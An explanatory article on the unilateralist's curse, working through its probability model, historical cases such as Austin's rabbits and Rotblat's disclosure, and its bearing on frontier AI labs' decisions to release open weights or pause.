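# The unilateralist's curse and lone decisions to release or halt AI

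## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning actors to take harmful steps too often when any one of them can act alone. It arises because the actor who judges a step most favourably decides for all of them. The idea applies to dangerous research, climate engineering and artificial intelligence (AI).

Suppose any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers the matter separately. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the earth's average temperature drops by almost one degree.

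Suppose also that the cooling does more harm than good. Some nations will estimate its value too high and others too low, and most of the estimates will probably still be negative. But the outcome depends only on the highest estimate, and the more nations there are, the likelier it is that at least one will overestimate the value enough to go ahead and harm everybody. If the cooling were beneficial, a few over-cautious nations would hold back, but this would usually do no harm because some other nation would very likely act anyway.

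*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out this case and the argument. The name is slightly older, since the paper's references include a 2012 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, also for the institute, with the curse in its title. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), kept the argument and added historical cases. Its remedy, the principle of conformity, is that actors should lower their readiness to act or block alone enough to cancel the curse.

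### The winner's curse

The argument is modeled on the winner's curse, a problem economists already knew from auctions. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971. As Thaler explained in *The Winner's Curse* (1988), several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each relies on its own experts. The experts are right on average, but their estimates vary widely, and the company whose experts guessed too high tends to win. It then loses money, or at least earns less than it expected. The variation could be very large. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

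In *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, Thaler and Imas (2025) describe the engineers' key insight that the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of those it enters, because it wins where its geologists were unusually optimistic.

Thaler reports an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 sealed-bid auctions among business students in Boston, selling jars of coins or other objects, each jar worth $8. The students' average guess at the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The average winner overpaid by about $2, even though the students typically guessed too low, because each jar went to the highest bidder.

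The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as the winner's curse, with acting in place of winning the auction. But while a bidder wants a bargain for itself and bears the loss if it guesses wrong, an actor under the unilateralist's curse wants what is best for everyone, and its mistake harms everyone.

### What the argument assumes

Here, an *actor* is a person, lab or government able to decide whether to take a step, and an *initiative* is that step. The argument depends on four assumptions about actors and initiatives, and it weakens or changes if any of them is false.

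The actors seek the common good, a term Bostrom and colleagues use broadly in the working paper. It includes the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, and may also include how wellbeing is distributed and things that are valuable in themselves. The key assumption is that the actors share this goal and disagree only about whether the initiative serves it.

The original argument assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, and that nobody gains by being the one who acts. Aerosols, for example, cool the earth equally whichever nation releases them. This assumption is easy to overlook in discussions of AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can), uses "unilateralist's curse" for a different situation,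 in which each player thinks the technology safer in its own hands than in a rival's. In that model, the worse the catastrophe a player fears, the readier it becomes to deploy first. That may well be a real danger, but it comes from rivalry, and it would remain if every player estimated the risks correctly but trusted itself more than the others.

The curse depends on the actors making independent errors, so that a larger group contains more extreme opinions. If all twenty nations relied on the same flawed climate model, either all of them would make the mistake or none would, and twenty nations would be no more likely to make it than one.

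One actor is also enough to cause the outcome. The nineteen nations that decided against cooling could not stop the twentieth, which did not need another nation to release aerosols as well.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every actor is public-spirited and every estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. A selfish actor may hurt others for its own gain, and a habitually optimistic one may make a mistake even when it is the only one able to act, but Bostrom and colleagues treat these as separate problems. The curse can even survive a general lean towards pessimism, as the coin jars suggest. As long as an occasional large overestimate remains possible, the chance that somebody acts wrongly grows with the number of actors, by a formula that the next section works through. A lab therefore cannot escape the problem by hiring conscientious people, and someone who did harm by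 acting alone need not have been reckless or greedy.

The argument describes *naive* actors, who act whenever their own estimate is positive and ignore what the inaction of others implies. Nineteen competent governments had looked at the same proposal and declined, and the twentieth nation in the example was naive because it gave that evidence no weight.

### Austin's rabbits and Rotblat's secret

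Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a case in which acting alone clearly turned out badly. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had rabbits sent from England to his estate in Victoria. He reportedly said that a few "could do little harm" and would provide "a touch of home" and some hunting. Twenty-four arrived, and six years later he told a newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate. The rabbits spread by about 100 kilometres a year, and they still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million annually. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues tested the story genetically in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022). Of 62 rabbits from across the mainland, 57 belonged to one closely related group, with ancestry traced to the part of England where Austin was born. Alves remarked, in *DNA profiling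 solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* (2022), that "just one person, or a few people" can have a devastating effect on an environment.

The genetic work also complicates the example. Five domestic rabbits came to Australia with the First Fleet in 1788, and many more followed over the next seventy years, but none of them spread far. Alves and colleagues argue that Austin's spread because they had wild ancestry and coped better with Australian conditions. A landowner in 1859 could therefore have reasonably but wrongly concluded from decades of experience that releasing rabbits was harmless. The story illustrates well how one actor can be enough, but it fits the other assumptions less well. Hunting contributes little to the common good, and although Bostrom and colleagues note that many people could have introduced wild rabbits, they name nobody who considered doing so and decided against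 it.

Joseph Rotblat's case comes closer to the pattern. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed that splitting a uranium atom released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction, and an explosion of unprecedented power, might be possible. He supposed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to keep silent, and others plausibly did the same for the same reason. After war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he set off the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. The CERN Courier dates his first disclosure slightly earlier, to a visit to Warsaw in August 1939, when he told the physicist Ludwik Wertenstein that a bomb was feasible. He repeated the argument to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, when he returned to Liverpool.

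Joseph Rotblat's motives were not selfish. He wrote that the idea of using his knowledge to build an atomic bomb was "abhorrent" to him, in a passage that opens the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* on him. In 1989 he told an interviewer that he had worked on the bomb only because he feared the Germans, according to the museum's transcript, *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its project long before, and he resigned. He came to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He very nearly fits the argument's prediction that the person who breaks a silence will have good intentions and an estimate that errs toward acting.

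Yet Bostrom and colleagues call only Austin's act clearly harmful. They write that it is "perhaps too soon to say" whether Rotblat's was, and they give the same verdict on *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in 1979, although the four governments thought to know the secret had each chosen to keep it. Their caution seems right. The farmland Austin's rabbits destroyed far outweighs the sport and nostalgia they provided. Rotblat's disclosure is harder to judge, because one would have to know whether Britain would have started its project without him, how near Germany might have come to a bomb, what nuclear weapons have prevented, what they have done and what they may still do. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat recalled that for a long time he could not rule out a German shortcut.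 He misjudged one important factor, but that does not settle whether his disclosure did more harm than good.

These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is, because there are few records of the many occasions when someone could have acted alone and sensibly didn't.

### Branch points in AI

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. He doubted that it matters much for the climate, since nations tend to negotiate such things slowly until the powerful ones at least grudgingly agree. He thought it matters most where society has not yet built safeguards, and he named future AI as a technology that is new, under-regulated and subject to *tail risk*, a small probability of extreme harm. Tail risks make the curse worse because there is little past experience to correct anyone's estimate, so the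 estimates spread further apart and the highest lies further from the truth.

Some decisions about AI also leave little room for correction afterwards. A *branch point* is a decision that sends the future of AI in one of two very different directions. For example, a *frontier lab*, a company that trains the most capable AI models, might consider releasing a model as *open weights*, which means publishing its trained parameters for anyone to download. Before the release, the lab can restrict the model or switch it off. Afterwards, nobody can recall the copies on machines outside the lab's control. Many releases are not branch points, but this one would be if the model gave many people a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack.

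Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse persists in a milder form when others can undo the initiative. Undoing it wastes resources, the damage may come before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may spend years doing and undoing each other's work. At a branch point, where the initiative cannot be undone, one actor's overestimate of its value can decide the outcome.

### Who decides

People use "unilateral" to describe a lab releasing a model, a government refusing to sign a treaty and a lab stopping its own research, although these cases differ in who determines the outcome.

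In its original form, the unilateralist's curse applies to initiatives that any one actor can carry out. If several labs could each build a model and publish its weights, the lab that judges publication most favourably decides for all of them. As a result, too many harmful initiatives go ahead.

If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, the signatory that judges it least favourably decides for all. This is an example of the *veto case*, in which any one actor can block an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues describe it as formally equivalent to the original case with the sign reversed, so that good initiatives fail too often. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some of those vetoes, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. The United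 States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. With a treaty to halt AI, the government most pessimistic about the treaty may also be the one most hopeful about AI.

In a *lone pause*, one lab stops its own work while the others remain free to continue, and the labs that continue decide whether the technology advances. The pausing lab withdraws only its own contribution. Its judgement, sound or mistaken, affects the others' work only if they choose to follow or cannot manage without it. It is therefore a mistake to warn such a lab that the most pessimistic actor is deciding for everyone, because its pause does not veto the others' work.

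## How the risk grows with the number of actors

Bostrom and colleagues turn the argument into a short calculation. An initiative has a true value V, which is positive if it serves the common good and negative if it does harm. None of the N actors knows V, so each estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of V. On this scale, V = −1 means that the initiative's harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it.

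Take that case. A single actor goes ahead wrongly only if its error is greater than +1. On the bell curve 84.1% of errors are smaller than that, so the chance of a mistake is 15.9%. With two actors, nothing happens only if both errors stay below +1, and since the errors are independent the chances multiply: 0.841 × 0.841 is 0.708. Somebody therefore goes ahead 29.2% of the time. For any number of actors the chance is

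P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the share of errors that fall below x. Here −V is 1, so F(−V) is 0.841.

With four actors P is 49.9%, and with five it is 57.8%, so Bostrom and colleagues are slightly off when they write that it passes 50% at four. With twenty actors, as in the aerosol example, it is 96.8%. They prove in their working paper that P keeps rising towards certainty as actors are added. The one exception is when errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit, because then no actor can make a big enough mistake to go ahead.

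Bostrom and colleagues call this the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a group's collective judgement improves as the group grows, provided its members are right more often than not and make independent errors. In the model, the average of five estimates typically misses the truth by about 0.45, and the average of twenty by about 0.22. But when anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts, and its error increases with the size of the group. The highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 too high, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 too high.

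### Good initiatives and vetoes

Now suppose the initiative is good, with V = +1. A single actor wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time. Five actors miss the opportunity only if all five underestimate its value enough to hold back, which has a probability of 0.159⁵, or about 1 in 10,000.

Going from one naive actor to five removes nearly all of the 15.9% chance of missing a good initiative, but it adds 42 percentage points to the chance of carrying out a bad one. If initiatives worth +1 and −1 were equally common, one naive actor would produce an average value of 0.34 per initiative and five would produce 0.21. Five would do better than one only if more than about 73% of initiatives were good. Someone who thinks nearly all new technology turns out well could therefore accept the model and still not worry much about the curse.

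When every actor holds a veto, the more likely error is blocking a good initiative. Suppose five governments must all approve an initiative, and each blocks it if its own estimate of the value is below zero. If V = +1, each government wrongly blocks the initiative 15.9% of the time, and at least one of the five does so 57.8% of the time. If V = −1, the initiative goes ahead only if all five mistakenly estimate its value above zero, which again has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the veto case with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world, living or dead, will weep for him. With so many veto holders, at least one refusal was likely, and Baldr stays in the underworld because one giantess refuses.

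### Relaxing the assumptions

The figures above assume that the actors' errors have a standard deviation of 1. If it is 2, the chance that at least one of five actors carries out an initiative with V = −1 rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. If it is 0.5, the chance falls to 10.9%. With five actors, the chance depends only on how bad the initiative is relative to how widely people misjudge it.

Very harmful initiatives are therefore unlikely to go ahead. With the standard deviation back at 1, the chance that at least one of five actors carries out an initiative is only 10.9% when V = −2 and less than 1% when V = −3. The expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm, is greatest when V is close to −1, where an initiative is bad enough to matter but close enough to the line for a well-meaning actor to misjudge it.

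That reassurance doesn't hold if disagreement grows with the stakes. An initiative with V = −10 and errors with a standard deviation of 10 goes ahead 57.8% of the time, as in the first example, but does ten times the harm. The tail risks that worried Armstrong plausibly follow this pattern. Real-world errors may also include more very large mistakes than a bell curve predicts, which would make the worst initiatives more likely to go ahead than calculated here.

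Shared optimism is a separate problem because it raises the risk even with a single actor. If every actor's estimate is 0.5 too high on top of its random error, a single actor carries out the V = −1 initiative 30.9% of the time instead of 15.9%, and at least one of five actors does so 84.2% of the time. A lower bar for acting has the same effect. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a benevolent planner without competitors would deploy the technology only when the total expected gain exceeded the harm from ruin. If rivalry led five labs to accept any initiative they thought better than −0.5, the chance that at least one would go ahead would again be 84.2%, even without shared optimism.

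Shared pessimism reduces the risk, but adding actors raises it again. If all estimates are 0.5 too low, five actors carry out the bad initiative 29.2% of the time, and ten do so 49.9% of the time. The same pessimism makes a single actor miss a good initiative (V = +1) 30.9% of the time. Extra actors help in this case, because all five would miss it only about 0.3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the curse may sometimes offset a group's excessive caution, but they suspect such cases are rare.

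*Correlated errors*, mistakes that actors share because they have the same data, training or incentives, change the result most. The working paper acknowledges that real actors are likely to have overlapping information and to be unsure how many others there are. A standard way to represent the overlap appears in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). Each error has two parts, a shared part that is the same for everyone and a private part:

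error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

Both parts follow the bell curve with standard deviation 1, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two actors' errors. When ρ is 0 the actors are independent, and when it is 1 they are in effect a single actor. For values in between, one works out the chance that nobody acts for each possible size of the shared part, and then averages over those sizes. The results for V = −1 are:

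| Actors | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 41.4% |
| 7 | 70.2% | 47.6% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 65.4% |

A correlation of 0.5 weakens the curse but leaves it substantial. Five actors are then about as dangerous as three independent ones, and twenty are about as dangerous as six.

Correlation also makes unanimous mistakes more common. The chance that all five actors miss a good initiative with V = +1 rises from 0.01% to about 1.5%. The effect is much larger in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem*, which simulates panels of AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in twenty million questions, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are all wrong about once in 66. So when labs have run the same tests and read the same papers, their unanimous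 agreement that a release is safe is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The formula has no term for reversibility, which affects how much harm a mistake does. With five independent actors and V = −1, the expected loss is 0.58 if nobody can undo the initiative. If others could undo it after a tenth of the harm had occurred, the expected loss would be about 0.06, plus the effort and expense of undoing it.

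Irreversibility also increases the risk over time, because actors who wrongly hold back can reconsider next year, but an actor who wrongly publishes something cannot take it back. Every new round of decisions is therefore another chance for someone to go ahead with a bad initiative. Suppose five actors reconsider the V = −1 initiative once a year, each time with fresh errors. By the third year, the chance that one of them has acted is 92.5%, the same as if fifteen actors had each decided once. This overstates the danger, since people tend to repeat their own mistakes and may learn something between years. Still, a member of a group that has declined an irreversible initiative two years running could still go ahead with it later.

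### How many actors are there in frontier AI?

Applying the formula to AI requires a value for N. According to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, five developers had the most computing power available in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American, partly because Epoch AI knows the American industry better and covered it first. Epoch AI also counts developers with less computing power as frontier developers if their models are competitive, such as the leading Chinese labs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post proposing a pledge among researchers, suggests a list of seven developers that includes Alibaba and DeepSeek.

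A reasonable count of frontier labs is five to seven, depending on whether the two Chinese labs are included. With independent errors and V = −1, the chance that at least one lab would mistakenly act is 57.8% for five labs and 70.2% for seven. Including the Chinese labs therefore changes the risk more than most other refinements of the count would.

N is the number of actors able to take one particular step, which may be very different from the number of frontier labs. If only two labs have a model with some dangerous ability, N is two for publishing such a model's weights, and it rises as other labs catch up. If the step is leaking a training method, every employee who knows the method is an actor, and N may be in the hundreds.

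The number of actors could also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That leaves hardware for others to compete with, although the top labs may take a larger share in future. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to remain with a few actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. With two dozen independent actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead when V = −1 is over 98%.

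### How far apart are the experts?

Experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk from AI. Researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

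Some of this spread comes from how the questions were worded. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who ran the survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. How catastrophe is defined matters even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a panel drawn from 272 experts estimated the chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. Their average estimate was 21.5% if governments and companies add no new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same date.

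Experts may also be picturing different futures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey on the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put that chance at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The formula's standard deviation should come from estimates of the value of one initiative, including its benefits, compared with not taking it, so the 23 points are the wrong figure to use. A researcher who puts total risk at 70% might think one more model release makes no difference, while another who puts it at 2% might think that release accounts for most of the danger. Some of the spread comes from differences in values, which cannot be counted as errors. A survey also cannot measure an error that everyone shares, because such an error moves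 every answer equally and leaves the spread unchanged.

Agreement among AI models can be misleading. Kauk put the same question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was about a fifth of the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published expert polls, and does not regard their answers as independent judgements. If labs relied on such models to assess risk, the labs' errors would become more correlated, and each lab would see the others agreeing with it.

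A more useful survey would describe one initiative and ask qualified people whether it would be good on balance. The share who said yes, p, could go into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, with no need to estimate V or the spread. Existing surveys ask broader questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Even a clear majority against a step would do very little to prevent it if anyone could act alone. If 60% of qualified people opposed the step and 40% supported it, five of them picked at random would include at least one supporter 92% of the time.

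A 2024 University College London survey came closer to measuring opinions of AI's overall value. Tech Brew (2025) reports that, of more than 4,200 AI researchers, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. If five of these researchers were picked at random to decide about AI as a whole, and any one of them could go ahead alone, the chance that at least one would is 98%. The chance that at least one would veto it, if each had that power, is 38%. The leaders of AI labs are not a random sample, because people who thought the risks greater are less likely to have founded one, so the real chance that somebody would go ahead is probably higher. We can't tell from this arithmetic whether going ahead or the veto would be the mistake, because that depends on V.

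## What a careful actor can do without consulting anyone

A naive actor goes ahead whenever it estimates that the action's net value is positive. It can do better, without speaking to anyone, by considering when its choice makes a difference. Suppose five labs could each publish the weights of a dangerous model. If any of the other four publishes, the weights are out whatever the fifth lab does. The fifth lab is *decisive*, meaning that its choice changes the outcome, only if the other four all hold back. Four competent labs that considered publishing and held back probably judged it harmful, so the fifth should decide as though it had already learned that the others were against publishing.

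The lab can decide as if the others will hold back, even if it thinks one of them will probably publish. If one does, the result is the same whatever the lab chooses.

Bidders at auctions can protect themselves in the same way. Armstrong describes underbidding, which economists call *bid shading*, as the simplest defence against the winner's curse. An oil company whose geologists value a tract at $10 million should ask what the tract is worth if every rival's geologists came up with a lower figure, since that is the situation in which it will win. Bostrom and colleagues write that a rational bid equals what the bidder would expect the tract to be worth on learning that it had won, which is less than its first estimate. In a real sealed-bid auction, the company would bid lower still to leave room for a profit. An actor facing the unilateralist's curse can only act or not act, so instead of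 lowering a bid, it requires a higher estimate before it acts.

The correction is reversed when one actor can veto a decision. A government that can block a treaty should suppose that every other government approves of it, and should block it only if the treaty still seems bad enough after taking their approval into account.

### How high to set the bar

The size of the correction depends on what the actor believed before it made its estimate. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the true values of initiatives follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so good and bad ones are equally common. Each actor's error follows the same curve, as in the previous section. Every actor goes ahead if its estimate exceeds a threshold T, and the problem is to find the best T.

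When only one actor can carry out the initiative, the best threshold for going ahead is an estimated value of zero. The actor's prior expectation of zero and its new estimate are equally reliable, so it should average the two. An estimate of +1 means that the initiative is probably worth about +0.5, and any positive estimate is a reason to go ahead because the average will also be positive.

With N actors, consider one whose estimate is exactly T. If T is the best bar, this actor must be indifferent between acting and not acting, after assuming that everyone else abstained. If it still expected the initiative to do good, the bar would be too high, and if it expected harm, the bar would be too low. So the best T satisfies

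expected value of V, given that one's own estimate is T and the other N − 1 are below T = 0

Written out in full, this is

∫ V × f(V) × f(T − V) × F(T − V)^(N−1) dV = 0

where f is the height of the bell curve and F, as before, is the share of errors below a given size. The term f(V) is how common initiatives of value V are, f(T − V) is how likely such an initiative is to produce an estimate of T, and F(T − V)^(N−1) is the chance that all the other actors' estimates fall below the bar. Bostrom and colleagues write down the group's expected gain and look for the T that maximises it, which comes to the same thing.

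For two actors the equation simplifies to

T × F(T/√6) = √(2/3) × f(T/√6)

and the solution is T = 0.54. For larger groups a computer has to solve it. The bar is 1 for four actors, as Bostrom and colleagues report, and about 1.13 for five. An actor in a group of four whose estimate is exactly +1 would, on its own evidence, expect the initiative to be worth +0.5. Supposing that the three others all came in below +1 brings that expectation down to zero.

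This removes most of the danger. If an initiative has V = −1, the chance that at least one of five actors carries it out falls from 57.8% to about 8%. However, the five also miss an initiative with V = +1 about 5% of the time, while naive actors would almost never miss it. With equal numbers of initiatives worth +1 and −1, five careful actors produce an average value of 0.43 per initiative, compared with 0.21 for five naive actors and 0.34 for a single naive actor. Having more actors is now an advantage, even though they don't communicate.

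### A game with two signals

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a different model and reaches a less comfortable result. It adapts one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, in which scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. In the post's version, n scientists share the same goal, and publication is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each scientist privately receives a good or bad signal, which is correct with probability p. The paper comes out if at least one of them writes it.

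Suppose each scientist simply follows the signal. A scientist with a good signal who turns out to be decisive can infer that the other n − 1 all had bad ones. One good signal cancels one bad signal, which leaves n − 2 bad signals, and the chance that publication is good is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2))

Suppose five scientists each get an independent signal, right 75% of the time, about whether publishing would do good, and the odds beforehand are even. If the other four follow their signals, a scientist's decision to publish changes the outcome only when all four got bad signals. In that case, even if the scientist's own signal is good, the chance that publishing would do good is 1 in 28, so the scientist should stay silent. Following one's own signal is therefore not an *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

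If all the scientists conclude that they should never write the paper, they stay silent whatever their signals, and their silence carries no information. A scientist with a good signal is then back to a 75% chance that publication is good, and should write. But if everyone realises this, silence becomes informative again, which restores the original reason not to write.

The way out is for scientists with a good signal to write only some of the time. They then have to be indifferent between writing and staying silent, which fixes the probability g with which they write:

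p × (1 − pg)^(n−1) = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)g)^(n−1)

The left side is the chance of getting a good signal and being decisive when publication is good, and the right side is the same chance when publication is harmful. The post gives the example of fifteen scientists with 75% accuracy, each of whom should write on a good signal about 15% of the time. At that accuracy, the results for different numbers of scientists are:

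| Scientists | Chance of writing on a good signal | Harmful paper comes out | Good paper goes unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 43.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 43% | 43.3% | 14.4% |
| 15 | 15% | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 42.3% | 19.2% |

Careful reasoning helps a great deal. Fifteen naive scientists would publish a harmful paper 98.7% of the time, and the risk climbs towards certainty as the group grows. Careful scientists avoid that climb, but they would still publish a harmful paper 42% of the time, which is a high rate of error for people who are reasoning perfectly. Averaged over good and harmful papers, five careful scientists would make a mistake 29% of the time and a very large group 31%, compared with 25% for one scientist deciding alone. A group would do far better by taking a majority vote.

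The two models give different results because they assume different kinds of evidence. In the bell-curve model, some estimates are much stronger than others, and a high bar picks out the rare actor with strong evidence. In the two-signal game, every good signal is equally strong, so the scientists can only hold back at random, which wastes what they know. Evidence about an AI model does vary in strength, from a vague impression to months of testing, so the bell-curve model, in which careful actors do better, is probably closer to the decisions that labs face.

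The balance of errors also depends on the stakes. If publishing a harmful paper is twice as bad as withholding a good one, a very large group with 75% accuracy publishes a harmful paper 18% of the time and withholds a good one 54% of the time.

The mathematics comes from jury theory. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied trials in which a conviction must be unanimous. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and a juror who privately thinks the defendant innocent may take this as a reason to convict. The chance of convicting an innocent person can therefore rise with the size of the jury. Similarly, one scientist is enough to publish, just as one juror is enough to prevent a conviction. A wrongful conviction corresponds to a good paper that nobody writes, which also becomes more common in the table as the group grows.

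Bostrom and colleagues knew most of this. In a note in their working paper, they describe actors who see a red or a green light that is right 75% of the time. They say these actors should act on green only with some probability, which falls as the group grows. Their remark that rationality lifts the curse, which the post suggests is too generous, is about a different situation. It follows a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, who proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same beliefs and all know one another's conclusions. The scientists in the game don't know one another's conclusions.

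Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, had proved the general result that if identical actors who cannot communicate all adopt the best shared strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it. He also showed that when the strategy involves randomising, one actor can change its probabilities without making the outcome worse on average. This makes the arrangement fragile. A scientist who always writes on a good signal does no harm in expectation while the others keep to 15%, so nothing discourages this, but if all fifteen do the same, they will again publish nearly every harmful paper.

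### What the actor has to know

An actor can do all of this reasoning alone, but it requires a good deal of information about the others. The calculations assume that everyone knows how many actors there are, how accurate they are, how common good initiatives are and how everyone else is reasoning. Besides overlapping information and uncertainty about the number of actors, Bostrom and colleagues note that people have different prior beliefs and limited ability to calculate, and that an initiative's value can seldom be expressed as a single number. They conclude that the method may typically be infeasible.

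Raising the bar for acting seems worthwhile even if an actor underestimates how many others could act. Suppose five actors each believe there are only two of them, and so set the bar at 0.54 instead of 1.13. The chance that at least one of them carries out an initiative with V = −1 is then about 27%. This is much higher than the 8% they would get with the correct bar, but less than half of the 57.8% that naive actors produce.

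Mistakes about how the others reason matter more. An actor's decision not to act is mild evidence against an initiative if that actor requires a high estimate, but strong evidence if it would have acted on any positive one. With two actors, a careful one should require an estimate of at least 0.54 if the other is equally careful, but 0.84 if the other is naive. A careful actor among four naive ones should require an estimate of about 3.3, which it would get for roughly one initiative in a hundred.

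A careful actor also can't stop the others by holding back. If V = −1, there is still a 49.9% chance that at least one of the four naive actors goes ahead. If only one actor switches to careful reasoning, the risk therefore falls only from 57.8% to about 50%, and most of the benefit comes when the others switch too.

Other actors' silence is evidence against an initiative only if they considered it and judged it harmful. A lab may not have used a training method because it never thought of it or cannot afford to try it, and a lab may keep its weights private because it sells access to them. An actor who counts these labs as votes against the initiative will be too cautious. The bar for acting should also be lower when actors' errors are correlated, because the others' silence is then weaker evidence.

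Sometimes an actor's decision doesn't settle the outcome, even if nobody else takes the first step. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages for catching such dangers. He thinks a large technology company that can put a new product in front of a great many people at once should not rely on its first judgement, because regulators are unlikely to undo a product that is popular but harms a large class of people. He sees less need for such caution in smaller companies, whose mistakes regulators can more easily correct. That distinction works for most products, but it fails for open weights, since a small company's release is as hard to recall as a large one's.

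### Whether people reason this way

Most people wouldn't work out an integral before deciding whether to publish, but they might still behave in roughly the right way. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is fairly optimistic about this and cites two studies. Hendricks and colleagues (2003) examined federal auctions of oil leases and found that the companies' bidding was impressively rational. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) ran jury experiments and found that individuals did respond to the odd logic of unanimity, although the theory predicted the juries' collective decisions less well.

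The auction result is weaker support than it looks. An oil company bids on many tracts, drills the ones it wins and finds out what they hold, and it loses its own money when it overestimates a tract's value. Even so, the industry needed the Atlantic Richfield engineers to point out the problem. An AI lab rarely has to decide whether to release a model, may never learn whether it chose correctly, and shares the harm from a mistake with everyone else.

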